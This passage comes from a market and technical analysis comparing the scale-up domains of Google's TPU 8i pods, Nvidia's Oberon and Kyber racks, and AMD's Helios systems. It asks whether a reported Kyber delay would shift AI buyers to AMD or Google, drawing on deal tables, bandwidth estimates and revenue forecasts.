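The average trip is half as long, at eight hops. Every hop uses capacity on another link. If each chip sends data evenly to all the others, as in a mixture-of-experts model, at most an eighth of its link capacity can carry its own data. The rest relays data for other chips. If Google arranged 9,600 chips as 20 × 20 × 24, the average trip would be 16 hops, and each chip could use at most a sixteenth of its link capacity for its own data.

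In Oberon, Helios and Kyber, switches forward the traffic between GPUs, so GPUs don't relay data for each other and each can use all of its link bandwidth for its own traffic.

Boardfly lies between the two. Compared with Google's own torus, it cuts the longest trip from 16 hops to seven, and Google says this reduces delay by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. These figures don't compare Boardfly with NVLink. Hops in different systems don't take equal time, so seven hops between TPUs needn't take seven times as long as a trip through one NVLink switch.

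Bandwidth is easier to compare. If a model's experts are spread evenly over 1,024 TPUs, 97% of the data each chip sends to other chips has to leave its group, because 992 of the 1,023 other chips are in different groups. That data can leave only through the five optical links on each board, which four chips share. Each chip has four external links and either two or three links to its neighbours on the board. If all of these links are equally fast and the 19.2 terabits per second includes both directions, each chip's share of the optical bandwidth is 0.4 to 0.5 terabytes per second, compared with the 3.6 that a GPU in Kyber would have.

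Multiplying each TPU's share by 1,024 gives a total of about 440 to 510 terabytes per second, compared with 518 terabytes per second for Kyber's 144 GPUs. So a TPU pod, which has seven times as many chips as a Kyber rack, would move about as much data under this kind of traffic, or up to twice as much if Google's figure counts only one direction.

Sensible operators would avoid such traffic. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 with one of its 256 experts on each TPU would fill eight groups, a quarter of the pod, so the pod could run four copies. More of each copy's data would stay within a group, but the domain for each copy would be 256 chips rather than 1,024. Kyber would have one or two experts on each GPU, so the TPU pod's advantage for this model is much smaller than the chip counts suggest. A model with several thousand experts could use more of the pod.

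A torus is better suited to training. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that training a dense model, one without separate experts, mostly involves exchanges between neighbouring chips, which take a single hop. For that work, a domain of 9,600 chips can act as one large machine, while 72-GPU racks would have to rely on their slower scale-out network to match it.

### The systems side by side

The bandwidth figures below count both directions. The Rubin Ultra memory ranges assume two dies per GPU. The low end is for the rumoured 12-layer stacks, and the high end is for the 16-layer stacks Nvidia announced.

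| System | Status, December 2026 | Chips in domain | Link bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Memory per chip (GB) | Memory in domain (TB) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shipping** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, Oberon | in volume | 72 | 3.6 | 288 | 21 | one switch between any two GPUs; NVLink over copper cables |
| AMD Helios, MI455X | first racks running, volumes rising | 72 | 3.6 | 432 | 31 | one switch; UALink over Ethernet |
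| **Announced** | | | | | | |
| AMD Helios, MI450X | launched, no shipping date | 72 | 3.6 | 288 | 21 | as above |
| Google TPU 8i | promised for 2026 | 1,024 | 2.4, or 4.8 if Google counts one direction | 288 | 295 | up to seven hops; Google's own links over copper and fibre |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, Oberon | GPU due in 2027 | 72 | 3.6 if Nvidia keeps the current switches | 384–512 | 28–37 | one switch; NVLink over copper cables |
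| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, Kyber | reportedly 2028, or a new design | 144 | 3.6 | 384–512 | 55–74 | one switch; NVLink through midplanes |
| AMD Helios 500, MI500 | due late in 2027 | more than 72 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | copper and optical links |

Counting dies wouldn't make the comparison any fairer, because AMD's dies are much smaller than Nvidia's. An MI455X has eight compute dies, so a Helios rack has 576, as many as the original Kyber design with four dies per GPU package, but the two racks aren't equivalent.

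### Could either rival overtake Rubin Ultra in 2027?

The claim about Google is true by chip count, but a Kyber delay isn't the reason. Google announced its 1,024-chip pod in April, when Kyber was still officially planned. An on-time Kyber would have had 144 GPUs, and even Nvidia's 576-GPU system would be smaller than Google's pod. Chu and colleagues pointed out in February that Google's TPUs worked at rack scale before Nvidia's first rack-scale system existed.

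The TPU pod would also lead on compute and memory. If Rubin Ultra's dies are as fast as Rubin's, a two-die Kyber would have about 5 exaflops, half of the pod's 10.3, and no more than a quarter of its memory. Nvidia leads on how quickly any two chips can exchange data, at least when traffic spreads across the whole domain. This is true of both Oberon and Kyber, so a buyer who needs fast, uniform links would not see Google as having overtaken Nvidia, even without Kyber.

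AMD's part of the claim does depend on Kyber. AMD's 2026 rack only matches Oberon in domain size and link speed. If Kyber had arrived on time, MI500 would have needed a domain of more than 144 GPUs to pull ahead, which AMD has never promised. With Rubin Ultra confined to Oberon, a domain of 73 GPUs would be enough. AMD has promised a "larger" domain, so it should pass Nvidia's main Rubin Ultra product whenever Helios 500 ships, unless Nvidia releases its Kyber replacement first.

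The weak point in AMD's plan is its use of optical links for MI500, which could run into the same problems that SemiAnalysis expected to hold back Nvidia's 576-GPU system. Burke counts this as a risk because AMD hasn't shipped such links in volume. If the optical parts are late for everyone, AMD would be limited to what it can connect with copper. Its larger switches would help, as would a layout like the leaked one, which keeps cables short by putting the switches between two racks of GPUs. However, cloud companies reportedly rejected Nvidia's own two-rack design.

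Nvidia could also technically keep the larger domain by delivering a handful of 576-GPU systems in 2027, since the leaked figure for AMD's MI500 is 256. But most customers would be choosing between the systems each company can deliver in quantity. AMD's would be a rack of undisclosed size, due at the end of that year, with a type of link AMD has not yet mass-produced.

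## Would a late Kyber rack move buyers to AMD or Google?

A late Kyber could move buyers to AMD or Google because the largest ones, AI laboratories and cloud companies, already use chips from several suppliers and can shift an order without starting from nothing. Nvidia's main advantage over those suppliers has been a complete rack that works as one computer. AMD matched the size of that rack in 2026 with Helios, and Kyber would put Nvidia ahead again in 2027. If Kyber is a year late, buyers have a year to order elsewhere, or to get better terms from Nvidia by threatening to.

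The Next Web argued in July that AMD and Google already win work from top AI laboratories and now had a rare technical opening. The Decoder reported that Shawn Oh of NH Investment & Securities thought doubts about Nvidia's expansion plans gave other platforms more room to compete. The supply-chain sources in Tu's article, however, expected Nvidia to stay dominant.

### Most of the large deals came first

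Buyers were spreading their orders across suppliers well before anyone reported a problem with Kyber. They usually measure these deals in gigawatts, the power the equipment will draw.

| Announced | Buyer | Supplier | Size | First deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | AMD | 6 GW | second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Oracle | AMD | 50,000 GPUs | third quarter of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Google | up to 1 million TPUs | 2026 |
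| February 2026 | Meta | AMD | up to 6 GW | second half of 2026 |
| before 22 July 2026 | Anthropic | Google, through Broadcom | 3.5 GW | 2027 |
| 20 July 2026 | Microsoft | AMD | not disclosed | second half of 2026 |
| 22 July 2026 | Anthropic | AMD | up to 2 GW | first half of 2027 |

AMD's deals with a stated size in gigawatts total 14 gigawatts, 12 of which came before July 2026. The Meta agreement, which AMD (2026) announced on 24 February, covers several generations of GPUs and begins with a custom chip for Meta's own workloads, which suggests that Meta plans to keep buying from AMD for some time. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* lists the 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPUs among the capacity Anthropic had already arranged, so that deal probably predates the Kyber story too.

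Microsoft's and Anthropic's deals with AMD came 15 and 17 days after SemiAnalysis's thread. Companies are unlikely to negotiate contracts of this size in two weeks. But large customers may have known about Kyber's problems before the public did. If SemiAnalysis was right that cloud companies had rejected NVL72x2, some of them already knew that Nvidia was considering a stopgap.

The equipment buyers ordered is better evidence than the dates. AMD is supplying Anthropic with MI455X GPUs in Helios racks, which have a 72-GPU domain, the same size as in Nvidia's Oberon. The first gigawatt starts arriving in the first half of 2027, before Kyber was due. Microsoft is buying the same rack, which AMD (2026) planned to start shipping in the second half of 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft is getting a larger domain than Oberon offers.

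An order placed because of a Kyber delay would probably be for AMD's next rack, Helios 500, or for Google's large TPU pods, with delivery from late 2027. Some of Anthropic's second gigawatt from AMD could arrive in that period, but AMD gave no date for it and described the whole deal as using the MI450 generation.

### The buyers' own reasons

Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned Kyber when explaining its deal. Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI workloads were growing faster than "any single infrastructure approach" could support. It presented Helios as an option for customers alongside its own chips, and planned to use it for inference (running finished models).

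Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company was securing capacity to meet demand, and that a range of hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". Anthropic was already running Claude models on an earlier AMD GPU, the MI355X. It also uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Both companies' silence about Kyber is only weak evidence that it didn't influence their deals, because they still need Nvidia's chips and have little to gain from criticising its products in public. But the reasons they gave, more capacity and more choice, are enough to explain the deals and would have applied even if Kyber had been on time.

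AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in 2025 it had granted OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it deploys AMD's GPUs. These terms work somewhat like a discount, and they complicate the claim about bargaining power. Large buyers evidently had plenty of bargaining power before July 2026, but AMD was the supplier making concessions. If Kyber's problems had left buyers short of alternatives, AMD would have had less need to make them.

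Nvidia's prices don't show much pressure either, since its revision for fiscal 2028 was a response to rising costs. Nvidia could still be giving some customers private discounts or earlier deliveries, neither of which would be visible publicly.

### Do buyers care about domain size?

A company that sells AI services cares about domain size mainly because it affects speed and cost. In the July note that also reported Kyber's replacement, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley argued that customers compare the total cost of producing each token, not the price of a chip. According to Wallstreetcn, he cited industry research that found Nvidia's systems still have the lower cost per token in many situations.

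AMD claims the opposite, that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than a Vera Rubin NVL72, or up to 23% lower cost per token (1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77). AMD estimated this for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and replies of about 8,000, and combined results for slow, medium and fast service. It also had to project the hourly price of both systems. If the two racks produced tokens at the same rate, AMD could get a 30% advantage by assuming that Helios rents for 23% less.

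Moore's claim and AMD's can both be true, because they cover different workloads and depend on different prices. In either case, a lower price can make up for a smaller domain. Suppose a Kyber rack would have produced 10% more tokens per GPU than an Oberon rack, at the same price per GPU. Nvidia could then match Kyber's cost per token by charging Oberon buyers about 9% less. AMD's claimed advantage over Vera Rubin is larger than that, and it would exist whether or not Kyber was late.

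The gain from Kyber may also be small. For the DeepSeek model tested on an NVL72, most of the benefit of spreading the experts across GPUs came before the group reached 64 GPUs. Buyers serving very large models to users who need fast replies have the most to lose from a delay, because a lower price wouldn't make up for slow replies. They are also the most likely to consider Google's pods, if their traffic suits a network in which chips relay data for one another.

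### Could AMD or Google fill the orders?

A dissatisfied Nvidia customer would need another supplier with chips to spare. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that demand still exceeded supply, according to *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (郑, 2026). Su said AMD was working to secure wafers, packaging, memory and other components, several of which were getting more expensive.

Nvidia and AMD both rely on TSMC to make their chips and on a handful of companies for high-bandwidth memory, which Google's TPUs also need. If Nvidia keeps ordering as many chips and as much memory for Oberon racks, its rivals can't grow much faster just because some customers would prefer them.

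Kovar reports that AMD's customers planned to install about three gigawatts of AMD equipment in 2027. At that pace, installing the 14 gigawatts in the table would take more than four and a half years, and that total excludes Oracle, Microsoft and AMD's smaller customers. The pace will presumably rise, but new customers still have to wait behind companies that signed earlier. Tom's Hardware placed even Anthropic behind OpenAI and Oracle.

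Anthropic signed with AMD in July 2026 for deliveries starting five to eleven months later. A buyer that signed in December 2026 and waited as long would get its first racks between May and November 2027. But Su also told analysts that AMD already knew which data centres its GPUs were going to. If that means most of its 2027 output is assigned, a large new customer might wait until 2028, when Kyber or its replacement could also be arriving.

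AMD could also miss its dates. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* reports that AMD plans a new rack-scale platform every year, roughly the pace Nvidia is reportedly struggling to keep with Kyber. A buyer who turns to AMD for more than 72 GPUs in one domain would still be waiting for an unfinished rack.

Google's pod carries less timing risk, since Google announced the chip for 2026. But Google is both a rival and a customer of Nvidia. Moore counts it among the four cloud companies that together provide about half of Nvidia's revenue, and The Next Web lists Google Cloud among the first eight partners for Rubin. A company could therefore move its work to Google's cloud and still rent Nvidia GPUs.

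### How hard is it to switch?

Many AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. A company that moves to AMD has to adapt that code to AMD's equivalent, ROCm, then test and retune it for speed. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the analyst Jacob Bourne: "Nvidia's CUDA moat remains formidable". Bourne also thought AMD's spending on ROCm and its growing list of customers were turning the company from a chip challenger into a competitor in whole AI systems.

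TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* likewise says Helios gives AMD the system-level platform it had lacked. This weakens the idea that Nvidia's advantage depends on Kyber. By the summer of 2026, customers who wanted a complete rack from a supplier other than Nvidia could order one without waiting to see whether Kyber was late.

Software is a smaller obstacle to switching for the biggest AI labs than for most companies. OpenAI works with AMD on Triton, a language for GPU programs that can run on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Anthropic is using Claude to tune its workloads for AMD's GPUs and to speed up work on ROCm, AMD's GPU software. AMD says common open-source tools for training and serving models, such as PyTorch and vLLM, already run on the MI455X. AI that writes code well should also make later moves to AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs easier.

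Even with this help, buyers need time to test new machines. Meta signed its agreement in February 2026 and was still validating workloads on Helios in late July. By early November it was among the customers running their first racks. Meta spent some of those months waiting for hardware, but it had already used earlier AMD GPUs, so a company new to AMD would probably need longer.

A Kyber delay may even remove one reason to switch. Customers who had to learn a new kind of rack anyway might have compared Kyber with AMD's and Google's systems before committing. If Kyber is late, their easiest choice is to order more of the Oberon racks they already know.

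### Is Nvidia losing share?

Analysts disagreed in the summer of 2026 about whether Nvidia was losing share. A Wallstreetcn headline of 30 June, a few days before the Kyber story, quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's share was eroding. In a note after the story, Moore wrote that Nvidia's overall share of AI computing had risen between 2024 and 2026. The summaries of Moore's note don't give percentages or specify whether share means spending, chips or computing power. SemiAnalysis may also have been describing a recent change that a two-year comparison would hide.

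AMD's third-quarter data-centre revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to $8.5 billion, while Nvidia's rose about 110%, from $51.2 billion to $107.6 billion. AMD therefore fell slightly further behind in relative terms. Revenue is only a rough guide to whether buyers are switching, because AMD's figure includes substantial sales of ordinary server processors. The comparison also leaves out most custom chips, since Google doesn't record a sale when it uses a TPU itself.

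These sales can't show the effect of the Kyber report, since customers had ordered most of the equipment long before July. Forecasts for 2027 are more useful. AMD expects its data-centre AI revenue to more than double, while Nvidia forecast growth of roughly 75% in total revenue for a financial year that covers nearly the same months. If AMD's AI revenue exactly doubled, AMD would gain a little share, with that revenue rising from, say, $5 for every $100 of Nvidia's revenue to about $5.70.

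In dollars, the gap between Nvidia's revenue and AMD's would widen. AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. Its 2026 revenue should be no more than about $54 billion, based on its quarterly figures and its fourth-quarter forecast of $17 billion. Growth of 80% would therefore add about $43 billion, while Nvidia's forecast implies an increase of more than $240 billion.

AMD's forecasts have risen since late 2025. CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs* reports that Su was already expecting tens of billions of dollars in 2027 from racks like Helios at that time. 郑 reports that the new growth forecast for 2027 is more than twice the rate AMD expected at the end of last year. The reported Kyber delay could explain part of that increase, but AMD also expects its server processor revenue to double, and those processors don't compete with Kyber.

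The timing doesn't point to Kyber either. On 4 August, a month after the thread, Su expected data-centre sales to double in 2027. StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* summarises AMD as saying on the same call that Helios was beating expectations mainly because of demand. In November, Su expected server processor revenue to roughly double and AI revenue to more than double, about the same forecast. If many buyers had turned to AMD in the meantime, the forecast should have gone up, unless AMD couldn't get the parts to serve them.

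### The laboratory that moved towards Nvidia

Moore's note also describes a customer that moved toward Nvidia. This unnamed developer of one of the most capable AI models had worked mainly on custom chips and used very little Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia's share of its computing had since risen to nearly 50%. Wallstreetcn and IT之家 both report that people in the market believed the customer was Anthropic.

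This shows that large laboratories can change suppliers at scale, which supports one step of the case for AMD and Google. It also shows that they can move to Nvidia as well as away from it. The laboratory must have made its choice before July, when Nvidia's largest rack on sale had 72 GPUs. It may have been counting on Kyber for later years, but it didn't need a 144-GPU domain to start using Nvidia.

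Moore concluded that custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs can grow together. This is easiest when chips are scarce, because a lab that already buys every GPU Nvidia will sell it can add AMD's without cancelling anything. But when electricity is scarce, a gigawatt of AMD racks uses power that Nvidia racks could have used. Moore wrote that power, land and construction were increasingly holding back the largest cloud companies, so chipmakers may compete more directly for each site by the time Kyber ships.

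If the laboratory is Anthropic, Nvidia's share there, now about half, could fall in 2027 because of contracts that have no known connection to Kyber. Anthropic has arranged 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs and up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, mostly for 2027 and later. It would have to add about 5.5 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment to keep Nvidia's share near half, and more if it also expands its use of Amazon's chips.
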